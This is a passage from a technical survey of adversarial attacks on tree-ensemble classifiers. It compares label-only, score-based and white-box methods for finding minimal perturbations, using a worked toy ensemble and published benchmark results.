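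| Iterations completed | Point on the boundary | Distance from x₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.900, 0.767) | 0.481 |
| 1 | (0.900, 0.713) | 0.453 |
| 2 | (0.900, 0.671) | 0.435 |
| 3 | (0.900, 0.637) | 0.423 |
| 10 | (0.900, 0.529) | 0.401 |

The point approaches (0.9, 0.5), at distance 0.40. There the line from x₀ meets the face at a right angle, so a step along the normal followed by a bisection leads back to the same place. The first three lines the attacker bisects, at angles of 33.7, 28.1 and 23.1 degrees, all pass through the small box, but bisection misses it each time, as it did on the 28-degree ray in the previous section.

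If the search instead starts inside the small box, it ends near the true minimum but does not settle exactly there. At the corner (0.60, 0.55), the average estimate points halfway between the normals of the two faces, at 45 degrees, while the line from x₀ to the corner is at 26.6 degrees. A step of length 0.028 followed by bisection leads to (0.600, 0.558), which increases the distance from 0.112 to 0.116. HopSkipJump as published returns its last point, so an attacker who wants a tight bound should record the smallest perturbation found during the search. The published rule for the sampling radius would give at least 0.056, so every sampled point would miss the 0.02-wide box, all labels would be the same, and the estimate would be zero.

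HopSkipJump also has an ℓ∞ version, which keeps only the sign of each component of n̂. On a flat face, every component except one is noise around zero, so the step moves all the other features up or down at random by the full step length. This is harmless if the region is wide in those features, but it can easily move the point out of a narrow box.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate local minima with three trees on a square of side 25. An attack that follows the boundary gets stuck at a point a. It would have to pass through (5, 10), which is further from x₀ than a, to reach a point b and then smaller perturbations. Their own attack uses the trees' structure and changes one leaf at a time, so it can move directly from a to b.

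HopSkipJump still finds fairly small perturbations on a real forest. Chen and colleagues tested it on random forests for MNIST digits, using a cut-off to turn every pixel into 0 or 1 before classification. With the cut-off at 0.1, the forest was 96% accurate, and after 1,000 queries per image about 96% of the perturbations had a size of 3 or less. A cut-off of 0.5 made the forest harder to attack. HopSkipJump then needed 3,000 queries to reach a median size of 3, and the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. More than 91% of MNIST pixels are below 0.1 or above 0.9, so moving one of them past the 0.5 cut-off takes a change of at least 0.4. A perturbation of size 3 can do this to at most 56 of the 784 pixels. Chen and colleagues did not compute r* for these forests, so the experiment does not show how close either attack comes to the minimum.

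### Restarting from other points

An attacker can repeat the search from different starting points and keep the smallest perturbation. On the worked ensemble, how the attacker chooses these points matters more than how many it uses. A random misclassified point has only a 0.4% chance of lying in the small box, so 100 random starts have a 33% chance of including at least one point in it.

For their untargeted experiments, Chen and colleagues instead blended x₀ with random noise and gradually raised the share of noise until the label changed. This moves the input along a straight line from x₀ and, if the increments are small enough, stops at the first misclassified region on the line. If the noise is a random point in the unit square, the line hits the small box 3.4% of the time and reaches the strip without touching the box 8.7% of the time. Otherwise it never reaches a wrong label, and the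 attacker draws a new point. About 28% of successful starts are therefore in the small box, and ten successful starts have a 96% chance of including at least one there. The search traced above began at (0.95, 0.80), and a gradual blend towards that point would have found the box first.

Restarts take a lot of computation on larger models. Xiao and colleagues ran Sign-OPT from up to 100 starting directions on a neural network for MNIST and compared the results with those of BOSH, their method for running many searches together.

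| Method | Starting directions | Average perturbation | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 1 | 1.07 | 25,456 |
| Sign-OPT with restarts | 30 | 0.98 | 771,283 |
| Sign-OPT with restarts | 100 | 0.91 | 2,567,382 |
| Pruning only | 30 | 0.99 | 161,183 |
| BOSH | 30 | 0.91 | 252,014 |
| BOSH | 100 | 0.87 | 829,865 |

A hundred times as many queries reduced the average perturbation by 15%. BOSH achieved the same reduction with about a tenth of those queries.

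### A pool of search paths

BOSH can run on top of any attack that improves a solution step by step. The attacker starts a pool of searches, usually 30, in random directions and lets each run for a while, then drops the worst half (successive halving) and adds some new directions. The searches run longer before each new round of cuts.

The new directions come from a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide where to search next. The attacker sorts every direction visited, including those of abandoned searches, by its distance to the boundary. One density function, l, describes where the best 20% of directions lie, and another, g, describes the other 80%. The attacker draws 100 candidates from l and keeps the one with the highest ratio l/g. (The main text of the paper asks for the lowest ratio, but the proof in its appendix supports the highest.) That proof shows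 that the expected improvement from trying a direction u is proportional to

1 / (γ + (1 − γ) · g(u)/l(u))

where γ is the share of directions counted as good. The expression is largest where good directions are common and bad ones are rare.

In the table, pruning alone saves queries but gives perturbations about as large as those from 30 separate runs. The rest of BOSH's improvement comes from the new directions, and Xiao and colleagues observed that the best final direction usually came from one of them.

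For boosted trees, they used OPT as the underlying attack and took two models from the earlier OPT experiments, one trained on MNIST and one on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset.

| Model | OPT alone | OPT with BOSH | Perturbations below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS (threshold 0.15) | 0.169 | 0.103 | 52% → 81% |
| MNIST (threshold 0.8) | 0.952 | 0.722 | 49% → 79% |

The average perturbation fell by 39% on HIGGS and 24% on MNIST. On a neural network for MNIST, BOSH reduced OPT's average by only 13%, from 1.09 to 0.95. Single runs of OPT had therefore given loose upper bounds on the tree models. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the Bayesian part, because Xiao and colleagues give neither query counts nor a comparison with plain restarts for trees. On the neural network, BOSH used almost 11 times as many queries as OPT alone, so some of the gain on trees may also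 come from trying more directions.

The worked ensemble suggests that this approach can miss a nearby box if no query lands in it, because the density functions then contain no information about it. Thirty random directions have a 65% chance of including one that points at the small box. If a sufficiently fine walk along that direction finds the box, its distance of 0.11 to 0.13 is well below the strip's 0.40, and the search survives the pruning. If no direction hits the box, the best directions cluster around 0 degrees, where the strip is nearest, and l favours more directions there.

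### Only plus and minus ones

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) reduces the number of possible directions. The attack aims for small ℓ∞ perturbations and considers only directions in which every feature changes by the same amount, up or down. With d features, there are 2^d such directions, which point to the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, a cube. Chen and Gu chose them based on results for neural networks, where good ℓ∞ attacks mostly end at such corners.

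RayS starts with a plus sign for every feature. It flips all the signs together, then each half of them, then each quarter, and so on down to single features. After each flip, the attacker uses one query to test the new direction at the smallest distance found so far. If the label is still the original one, the attacker discards the direction. Otherwise, the attacker finds the new direction's distance by bisection and keeps the flip if that distance is shorter. Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, the search ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. The proof can fail on trees because the one-query test has the same weakness as Sign-OPT's and can reject a direction with a closer misclassified box.

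On the neural network ResNet-50, the attack found perturbations of at most 0.05 for 99.8% of images within 10,000 queries per image, compared with 19.9% for HopSkipJump. On an MNIST network, where the limit was 0.3, it succeeded on every image with an average of 107 queries. Chen and Gu did not test the attack on trees.

On the worked ensemble, RayS can search four directions, all diagonal. Along the diagonal towards the upper right, x₁ and x₂ rise by equal amounts. To enter the small box, x₁ must rise by 0.10 to 0.12 and x₂ by at most 0.07, so the ray passes above the box and reaches the strip after a rise of 0.40. The diagonal towards the lower right also reaches the strip at 0.40, and the other two reach no wrong label inside the square. The best result RayS can return is therefore 0.40 in ℓ∞, four times the true value of 0.10. Extra queries and finer walks cannot improve it, because no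 allowed direction passes through the box.

For some models, restricting the attack to corners of the cube doesn't increase the ℓ∞ size of the smallest change that flips the label. Suppose that when a change to a feature helps flip the label, a larger change in the same direction never undoes the flip. The attacker can then enlarge every change to match the largest one without increasing the ℓ∞ size, and the result is a corner of the cube. Trees B and C don't meet this condition because each gives +1 only within a narrow interval.

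### Comparing directions without locating the boundary

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) saves further queries by not bisecting each promising direction. Its Approximation Decision Boundary method uses the same plus and minus directions as RayS. The attacker flips two blocks of signs to get two new directions and tests both at the current best distance. If both give the original label, the attacker drops them. If only one gives a wrong label, it becomes the new best direction, and the tested distance becomes its upper bound. If both give a wrong label, the attacker tries other distances until only one does or the range of distances becomes very small.

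A basic version tests the midpoint of the remaining range, and a second version tests the median of the estimated distribution of boundary distances. If a proportion a of directions have their boundary within the tested distance, and the two directions are independent, the chance that exactly one gives a wrong label is 2a(1 − a). This chance is greatest at the median, where a = ½ and it equals one half. Separating the directions then takes an average of two attempts of two queries each, which matches the four queries that Wang and colleagues report.

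They tested the method on six image classifiers but not on trees. On the worked ensemble, it can search only the same four diagonals, so it cannot do better than 0.40 there either. It is also less suited to bounding r* because it stops as soon as the perturbation is within a chosen size, even if a smaller one would be easy to find. When two directions remain tied, the published algorithm returns the latest midpoint without testing it. The attacker therefore needs one more query to confirm that the label is wrong at that distance before using it as an upper bound.

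### Label-only attacks on trees since 2025

Two recent studies did attack trees. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) propose an attack for tables with mixed feature types and include boosted trees among the models they consider. The attack bisects to the boundary, then moves one feature at a time back towards its original value and keeps each change that leaves the label wrong. They call it label-only, but it ranks the features by SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a model's output and usually require scores or a substitute model. They report success rates above 90%, but these do not measure how close the perturbations are to r*. Moving features back one at a time can also get stuck in a local minimum. From (0.95, 0.80) in the worked ensemble, resetting x₂ to 0.5 and lowering x₁ as far as possible leads to the same 0.40 as before.

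Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran HopSkipJump on random forests and XGBoost models that detect phishing and network attacks. They also ran ZOO, a score-based attack that estimates a gradient from small test steps, but it hardly lowered XGBoost's accuracy on the phishing data. They attribute this to the flat regions of the model's output. HopSkipJump avoids the problem by sampling at the boundary, but they ran it on 120 test inputs with only eight iterations of 20 sampled points each. At a flat face, each sampled label gives the sign of one slope, as in Sign-OPT, so the formula by Ma and colleagues from the previous section applies. For their dataset with 83 features, a normal estimated from 20 perpendicular vectors would typically be about 67 degrees off. An attack with so few queries may stop well before it reaches even the nearest point of its first face.

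## What more queries and richer answers buy

As the query budget grows, the upper bounds from label-only attacks on boosted trees tighten quickly at first and then hardly at all, often while still well above r*. An attacker who also sees the model's scores can find regions that could not be found from labels alone, but only by changing features enough to cross a split threshold.

### Counting the queries

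Bisection takes few queries. Narrowing an interval of 0.5 to less than 0.001 takes 9, because 2⁹ = 512, and ten more make the interval about a thousand times narrower still. Most of the queries go to choosing where to move next. In their 2020 comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that one iteration takes 200 queries for Sign-OPT and 100 to 632 for HopSkipJump. An OPT step takes about 220, so 30,000 queries allow at most 136 steps, even before counting the line searches and the choice of a starting direction.

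Some published counts leave out most of these queries. Kazoom and colleagues describe their attack on tabular models as needing few queries, but they report iterations, capped at 10. For XGBoost on the forest-cover and credit-card datasets, the attack averaged 10 iterations, equal to the cap. The iteration counts don't show how many queries the attack used to find a first misclassified input or to perform bisection.

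They also leave out the SHAP values that the attack uses to rank features. An attacker who has the trees can compute these values with little compute, but then the attack is no longer black-box. An attacker without the trees can use KernelSHAP, which runs the model on many mixtures of the input and background data. Rajhans and Khawarev use it on a neural network with 200 feature subsets and 100 background rows. At those settings, explaining one input takes about 20,000 model evaluations, far more than the attack is likely to need.

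### What longer runs gained on boosted trees

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues ran OPT on two boosted models built with the LightGBM library. The HIGGS model has 255 trees, and the MNIST model has 100 trees with up to 100 leaves each and classifies 98.09% of digits correctly. They stopped the attack at three points and reported the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations at each. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how much that average fell for each doubling of the queries since the previous row.

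| Model | Average queries | Average perturbation | Reduction per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.346 | – |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.218 | 28% |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.170 | 16% |
| MNIST | 5,125 | 0.611 | – |
| MNIST | 11,858 | 0.558 | 7% |
| MNIST | 32,230 | 0.551 | 1% |

The version Cheng and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2019 has the same figures. Using seven times as many queries halved the average perturbation on HIGGS, but using six times as many on MNIST cut it by only a tenth, with the last 20,000 queries reducing it by about 1%. The HIGGS average was still falling when the longest runs ended, so 0.170 partly reflects where the researchers chose to stop.

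In the shortest HIGGS runs, OPT also cannot have measured all 100 of its starting directions carefully. A run of 4,229 queries allows at most about 42 per direction on average, even if the later steps used none. The walk in the released script has 99 points, so OPT must have measured most of these directions more coarsely or dropped them early.

### Why a flat curve is no sign of r*

When a run stops improving, there may still be a closer label change elsewhere. In the HopSkipJump search on the worked ensemble that started from (0.95, 0.80), the first ten estimates of the normal use about 2,250 queries with the published sample sizes, by which time the distance has levelled off at 0.401. All later queries together can reduce the distance by at most another 0.001, although r* is 0.112.

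In experiments by Cheng and colleagues on a neural network for MNIST, the Boundary Attack's average perturbation fell only from 1.122 to 1.109 as its queries rose from about 60,000 to 143,000. OPT reached 1.049 with about 52,000 queries, so the small drop was not a sign that the Boundary Attack had reached the minimum. The researchers could also compare OPT with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box attack that follows the network's gradient, which reached 0.992. They had no comparable benchmark for the boosted trees, so they could not tell whether 0.551 on MNIST was close to the minimum.

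On the same HIGGS model, Xiao and colleagues later got an average of 0.169 with OPT alone, almost exactly the earlier result, and 0.103 with BOSH. OPT's longest runs had therefore ended far above r* on average.

The MNIST figures do not match in this way. Xiao and colleagues report 0.952 for OPT alone on what they describe as the same MNIST model, compared with 0.551 in the original experiments. Their BOSH result, 0.722, is also higher than 0.551. Different test images, attack settings or input scaling could explain the difference, but Xiao and colleagues do not comment on it. Their experiment therefore shows that BOSH improved on their own OPT runs, but not that 0.551 was too high.

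### Longer runs or more starts

It makes sense to continue a run while it is still improving quickly. Once it has levelled off, the same queries usually help more in a new run from a different starting point. In the worked ensemble, seven HopSkipJump runs that start from gradual blends with noise have a 90% chance of including at least one in the small box, while a single run seven times as long still has only a 28% chance.

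The choice is harder for the HIGGS model. About 29,600 queries would cover either one long run, with an average perturbation of 0.170, or seven short runs, with an average of 0.346. The short runs would give a tighter bound only if the smallest of the seven perturbations were typically less than half their average. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the two options.

Restarts can help more when results vary widely between starting points. Xiao and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack from about 400 starting points on one digit, again on a neural network, and most of the final perturbations were between 1.41 and 1.47. Picking the best of such similar runs cannot help much, and BOSH improved that attack's MNIST average by only 5%. Sign-OPT's results on a boosted-tree model varied threefold for a single digit, so restarts can help much more there. Zhang and colleagues also tried between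 1 and 40 starting points on tree ensembles and found that more starts could give smaller perturbations, but the computation required rises in proportion to the number of starts.

The model's owner can run many queries more easily than an outsider, because the only limit is computing time. On boosted trees for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, Zhang and colleagues' Sign-OPT runs took 4.4 seconds per image with 20 threads, and running the model took up 73% of that time. An outsider faces charges, possible detection and rate limits. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service allowed in 2019, one OPT attack with 29,598 queries would take about 16 minutes. At the same rate, the 100 Sign-OPT restarts that Xiao and colleagues ran on each image would take almost 24 hours per image. A tester who keeps to a realistic attacker's query budget learns what that attacker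 could find, but may get a much looser bound on r* than the tester's hardware could produce.

### What a score adds to a label

The minimal perturbation r* does not depend on what the attacker can see, so a tester who has access to the scores may as well use them. For two classes, Andriushchenko and Hein use the functional margin y·F(x), the correct label times the model's sum, which is positive when the model classifies the input correctly. In the worked ensemble, the margin at x₀ is (−1) × (−1.5) = 1.5. A score gives the size of the margin as well as the sign, which is all a label gives. If the model turns F into a probability with the logistic function, as boosted classifiers usually do, the probability of class +1 is 18% at x₀, 38% at (0.61, 0.5) and 62% in the small box.

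A simple random search shows how many queries this can save. Suppose the attacker on the worked ensemble can change each feature by up to 0.12. To reach the small box, x₁ and x₂ must each land in an interval that covers one twelfth of its permitted range. A random point in the permitted square therefore changes the label with probability 1/144, so an attacker who sees only labels needs 144 queries on average.

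An attacker who sees scores can change one randomly chosen feature at a time and keep any change that reduces the margin. The first useful change takes 12 queries on average, because either feature will do. The second takes 24, because half the attempts change the feature that is already right, so the total is 36. The reduction in queries grows quickly with the number of changes that are needed together. If five features each had to land in an interval of this relative size, the search would need about 249,000 queries on average with labels and about 137 with scores.

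Scores help here because each useful change affects the sum separately. Suppose a single deeper tree replaced Trees B and C, and gave +2 only when both features were in the right intervals. The labels within the permitted square would be the same, but the margin would stay at 1.5 until both features were right, so scores would give this attacker no more guidance than labels.

### Why small test steps find nothing

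ZOO, a score-based attack from 2017, was designed for neural networks and estimates the gradient with finite differences. In the form that Rajhans and Khawarev use, the attacker raises one feature at a time by a small amount δ and records the change in the loss L, a number that grows as the model does worse on the correct label:

ĝⱼ = (L(x + δeⱼ) − L(x)) / δ

Here eⱼ is the vector with a 1 for feature j and 0 for every other feature. A full estimate for d features takes d + 1 queries. The attacker then moves each feature up or down according to the sign of its estimate.

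Inside a box, the two terms in the numerator are equal, so the estimate is zero unless the test step leaves the box.

A larger δ does not solve the problem. In the worked ensemble, Tree B gives +1 only if x₁ rises by 0.10 to 0.12, and Tree C only if x₂ rises by 0.05 to 0.07, so no single δ reveals both. Repeating the queries does not help either, because the model returns the same scores each time and there is no random noise to average out.

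### Large random changes

Two other score-based attacks replace these small test steps with large random changes. In Square Attack, the attacker changes a random part of the input (a square of pixels, for images) within the permitted size ε and keeps the change if the loss rises. In the Cube attack, which Andriushchenko and Hein designed for tree ensembles, the attacker moves a few random features to the limit ε and keeps the change if the functional margin falls. Such large changes can cross many thresholds at once, and the attacker can tell from the new score whether their combined effect was useful.

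Zhang and colleagues compared Cube with two label-only attacks on boosted trees for nine datasets. The table gives the average ℓ∞ perturbations for six of those datasets. For datasets with more than two classes, the tree count includes only the trees for the two classes involved in an attack.

| Dataset | Trees | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.530 |
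| diabetes | 20 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| ijcnn | 60 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| covtype | 160 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.036 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 400 | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 |

Cube found the smallest perturbations of the three attacks on all seven datasets whose ensembles had at least 60 trees, but not on breast-cancer or diabetes, which had the two smallest ensembles. One possible reason is that a sum of four trees takes only a few different values, so the margin gives little information beyond the label. But these two datasets also have the fewest features and training examples, and this comparison can't separate these explanations.

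Part of Cube's advantage may also come from restarts. Zhang and colleagues ran Cube from 20 starting points but ran each label-only attack from just one. They compared running times, not query counts, and Cube took almost twice as long as Sign-OPT on HIGGS.

On the worked ensemble, Cube cannot find the small box. With ε = 0.12, it can move x₁ to 0.62, and the query returns a lower margin of 0.5. It then has to raise x₂ by between 0.05 and 0.07, but it can only change x₂ by 0.12 in either direction. Its best result, like that of RayS, is just over 0.40.

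### Three attacks on the same security models

Rajhans and Khawarev's 2026 study is the most direct comparison of labels and scores on trees described here, because they ran ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump on the same models. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of four datasets: one of phishing web addresses (48 features), two of network attacks, UNSW-NB15 (43 features) and NF-ToN-IoT (10), and one of encrypted traffic, HIKARI-2021 (83). They rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and let the attacks change every feature by up to 0.30, without checking that the result was a possible web address or network flow.

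They summarise each attack in a Robustness Index, the model's accuracy under attack averaged over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.30:

RI = (1/0.30) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to 0.30

Like accuracy under attack, the index can only overstate a model's robustness, and a lower index means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
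| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
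| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

If an input whose label an attack changes at one perturbation size counts as misclassified at every larger size, then 0.30 times the index is the average size at which the attack first succeeded. This average uses 0.30 for inputs whose label it never changed and 0 for inputs the model already got wrong. For XGBoost on the phishing data, it is about 0.29 with ZOO, 0.20 with HopSkipJump and 0.11 with Square Attack. Someone who had run only ZOO would have concluded that small changes hardly affect this model.

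On the phishing data, ZOO had the largest query budget, using 20 steps of 49 queries, or 980 per input, at each perturbation size. Square Attack used 150 queries, and HopSkipJump's eight short iterations took 160 plus those for bisection. ZOO was still the least successful attack on XGBoost, with more than six times the budget of the most successful one. It also received scores, while HopSkipJump did better with only labels, so richer answers are of little use to an attack that queries the wrong points.

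HopSkipJump and Square Attack used more similar numbers of queries, so comparing them is a better test of the value of scores. Square Attack was stronger on all eight models, by 0.01 to 0.66. Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that searching along the boundary becomes harder with more features. The small gaps on NF-ToN-IoT, which has 10 features, fit this explanation, but the gap of 0.01 for the phishing forest, which has 48, does not.

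They also did not test whether HopSkipJump would catch up if given more queries. The comparison shows that scores help a great deal when queries are scarce, but not how much they would help an attacker who can send thousands.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Rajhans and Khawarev tested HopSkipJump on 120 inputs and the other two attacks on 300. With 120 inputs, an accuracy of about 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04. The gap of 0.29 between HopSkipJump and Square Attack on the phishing XGBoost model is much too large to be sampling error, but a gap of 0.01 is too small to distinguish from it.

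The indices in the table also come from single runs. For XGBoost, the researchers repeated the comparison of ZOO and Square Attack with five random seeds. The average gap on the phishing data was 0.575, with a standard deviation of 0.029, compared with 0.618 in the single run. The average gap on the other three datasets was between 0.53 and 0.55. They report no repeats for HopSkipJump.

Rajhans and Khawarev's results table gives the UNSW-NB15 forest an index of 0.806 under ZOO, but their discussion gives 0.949. They use the higher figure to suggest that ZOO works better on forests when there are fewer features. Their HIKARI-2021 result is evidence against this, since ZOO was slightly stronger on that dataset, with 83 features, than on NF-ToN-IoT, with 10.

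### Whether more queries would have rescued ZOO

Rajhans and Khawarev also tested whether ZOO had failed on XGBoost because it made too few queries. In one test, they varied the share of features in each gradient estimate from 12% to 100%. In the other, they estimated the gradient again after every step and varied the number of steps from 20 to 200. On the phishing data, the XGBoost model's index stayed at 0.970 in the first test and 0.920 in the second, while the forest's index fell slightly, from 0.957 to 0.926 and from 0.843 to 0.820. On UNSW-NB15, using more features lowered the XGBoost index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 that Square Attack achieved, and adding steps did not steadily improve the attack.

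They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's piecewise-constant output. The tests rule out a shortage of queries as the cause on the phishing data, but the researchers neither state nor vary the length of the test step δ. If δ is too short to leave the box, every additional query returns the same score, which would produce the flat line they observed. A longer δ might have made ZOO somewhat stronger, although the worked ensemble suggests that no single length would suit all features.

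ZOO did better on the forests. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to averaging, which they say makes the boundary smoother, but a forest's output is also constant inside each box. The difference in tree depth could explain the result without any smoothing. On the phishing and UNSW-NB15 data, both kinds of model had 200 trees, but the forest's trees could be 12 levels deep and XGBoost's only 6, so the forest could have about 65 times as many splits. With more splits, a test step of a given length is more likely to cross one.

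The researchers also found that ZOO's perturbations rarely changed XGBoost's label but considerably changed its SHAP values. For a tree ensemble, the SHAP values they computed change only when the input crosses a threshold, so the perturbed inputs must have crossed some. The final perturbations were therefore large enough to alter the model's computation, but ZOO's estimates provided little information about which thresholds to cross.

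The models' indices were low under Square Attack, but training might make them harder to attack. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained the models with inputs perturbed by Square Attack added to the training data. For XGBoost on the phishing data, the index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. The phishing forest's index under Square Attack fell slightly, from 0.769 to 0.720. XGBoost's large gain on the phishing data may overstate the increase in r*, because Square Attack was used both to generate the training examples and to measure the improvement. The results for XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 are better evidence of a real improvement, since the index rose by between 0.045 and 0.081 under all three attacks.

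A tester can run all of these attacks on each input and keep the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Rajhans and Khawarev report each attack separately, but different attacks may succeed on different inputs. Even the lowest index in each row of their results may therefore be higher than combining the three attacks would have given.

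## Attacks and verifiers that read the trees

An attacker with access to the trees can compute the position and label of any box, however narrow, without landing a query in it. But a real ensemble has far too many boxes to check one by one. A white-box attack checks some of them and returns an upper bound on r*, while a verifier has to account for all of them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls these tasks auditing and verification, respectively. Distances in this section are in ℓ∞ unless stated otherwise.

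### Which leaves go together

An input's leaf tuple lists the leaf it reaches in each tree. In the worked ensemble, each tree's leaves are numbered from low to high values of its feature, so Tree A has leaves A1 and A2. The original input x₀ = (0.5, 0.5) has the leaf tuple (A1, B1, C1), and the small box has (A1, B2, C2). The strip contains three tuples, which combine A2 and B3 with each leaf of Tree C.

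Some combinations are impossible, such as A2 with B2, because A2 requires x₁ to be above 0.9 and B2 requires it to be at most 0.62. A tuple is valid if the boxes of its leaves share at least one point.

If every two boxes in a list overlap, all of them share a common box, so it is enough to check them in pairs. Chen and colleagues use this fact in their verification paper. It holds because, for each feature, the shared interval runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. Those two limits come from boxes that overlap, so the first must be below the second, and the interval is non-empty. This isn't true of shapes in general, since three discs can overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point.

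An ensemble of 100 trees with 256 leaves each has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible lists of 100 leaves, one from each tree, which is too many for any computer to check. But whether a list is valid depends only on its pairs of leaves, and a computer can check all of the roughly 324 million pairs of leaves from different trees. The remaining problem is to find the valid list nearest to x₀ whose leaf values add up to a different label, since its distance from x₀ is r*.

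### LT-Attack

In LT-Attack, published in 2020, Zhang and colleagues search the leaf tuples by changing one leaf at a time:

1. Find a misclassified input and its leaf tuple.
2. List the valid tuples that differ from the current one in exactly one leaf, and add up the leaf values of each to get its label.
3. Among the misclassified tuples, pick the one whose box is closest to x₀, and move there if it is closer than the current box.
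4. Repeat until no misclassified neighbour is closer.

The attacker can skip most trees in the second step. The point in the current box nearest to x₀ can get closer only by crossing an edge that blocks it, and that edge belongs to one tree's leaf. Changing another tree's leaf leaves the edge in place. The attacker therefore considers only the trees that supply a blocking edge, which Zhang and colleagues call bound trees. For each one, the attacker intersects the boxes of all the other trees' leaves, passes this intersection down the tree, and collects the leaves it reaches. Each new tuple changes only one leaf value in the sum, so the attacker does not need to run the whole model again.

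These lists are short. In attacks on the 400-tree MNIST model, an average of 125 trees were bound trees, and the attacker had 368 neighbouring tuples to check. The search stopped after about 159 iterations. On the 300-tree HIGGS model, there were only 24 neighbours to check. According to Zhang and colleagues, checking such a list takes about as much computation as evaluating the full model once, while Sign-OPT evaluates it 200 times per iteration.

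They also tried two simpler kinds of neighbour on MNIST. Checking every leaf of every tree gave somewhat smaller perturbations but took 23 times as long as LT-Attack. Moving one feature at a time was faster, but the perturbations were about twice as large. Reaching a leaf may require changing several features together, which a one-leaf change does in a single move.

Real ensembles often repeat the same threshold in several trees, especially for images, where pixels take only 256 values. Crossing such a threshold changes several leaves, so LT-Attack also allows these moves. It takes 20 random misclassified inputs, moves each closer to x₀ by bisection, searches from there, and returns the best result. When a search gets stuck, it tries up to 300 random changes to the current point and continues from any that improves on it.

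On the worked ensemble, a single search can still miss the small box. Suppose it starts at (0.95, 0.80), with distances in ℓ2. The leaf tuple is (A2, B3, C3), and the point of its box nearest the input is (0.90, 0.57), at distance 0.406. Trees A and C are the bound trees. Replacing A2 with A1 restores the original label, but replacing C3 with C1 keeps the label wrong and reduces the distance to 0.400. Tree A is now the only bound tree, and replacing A2 with A1 still restores the original label, so the search stops. LT-Attack reaches the nearest point of the strip in one move, while HopSkipJump needed about 2,250 queries to get almost as close from the same input. But neither search finds the small box, which differs from the final tuple in all three leaves. Starting LT-Attack inside the small box would immediately give its nearest corner, and so r*.

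Zhang and colleagues prove that the final tuple is slightly better than a local optimum. Every one-leaf change that would bring the box closer to x₀ must restore the original label, because otherwise the search would have continued. By their theorem, no valid combination of these changes gives a closer misclassified tuple either. With two classes, this follows because the model sums the trees' outputs. If the current sum is on the wrong side of zero by S, each change moves it back by at least S, and several together move it back further.

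In the worked ensemble, the guarantee doesn't cover the small box. B2 is not valid alongside A2, and C2 on its own increases the distance, so neither leaf is among the changes the theorem combines.

### Searching the training data, or one feature at a time

Yang and colleagues proposed a more general attack in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019). The attacker divides the input space into convex regions in which the label is constant, and searches for the region closest to the input that has a different label. This works for nearest-neighbour classifiers as well as for trees, whose regions are the boxes. Searching every region gives r* exactly, but large ensembles have too many regions to search.

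The approximate version that Zhang and colleagues tested searches only the boxes that contain training examples of another class. The attacker therefore needs the training data as well as the trees, and the running time depends on the number of training examples. An attack took less than a thousandth of a second on breast-cancer, which has 546 examples, and 55 seconds on HIGGS, which has 10.5 million. The attack also misses every box that contains no training example. If the worked ensemble had 1,000 training examples drawn uniformly at random from the unit square, the small box would have only a 33% chance of containing at least one.

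Kantchelian and colleagues designed a greedy ℓ0 attack, which aims to change as few features as possible. At each step, it makes the single-feature change that moves the sum furthest towards the wrong label. To find that change, it passes a partly specified input down each tree and abandons a branch as soon as it would require changes to two features. It therefore visits each node at most once, which is faster than running the model separately for every threshold. The attack was fast enough to generate more than 11 million inputs for training a more robust model. On the worked ensemble, the first step raises x₁ above 0.9, which flips the label.

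### Why finding r* is hard in general

Kantchelian and colleagues give a short proof of NP-completeness that translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about trees. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of m clauses such as "u or not v or w", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

The translation uses one feature for each variable, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each of the m clauses becomes a tree that splits on its three variables. Only one path makes the clause false, and its leaf has the value −m, while all the other leaves have the value +1. If an input satisfies every clause, the trees' values sum to m. If it violates at least one, the sum is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. An input with a positive sum therefore exists exactly when all the clauses can be true together.

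For an arbitrary ensemble, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input, at any distance from x₀, receives the other label. No algorithm can therefore do this in polynomial time for every ensemble unless P = NP. But the proof uses specially constructed trees, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles trained on real data may be easier. They computed r* exactly for several such models.

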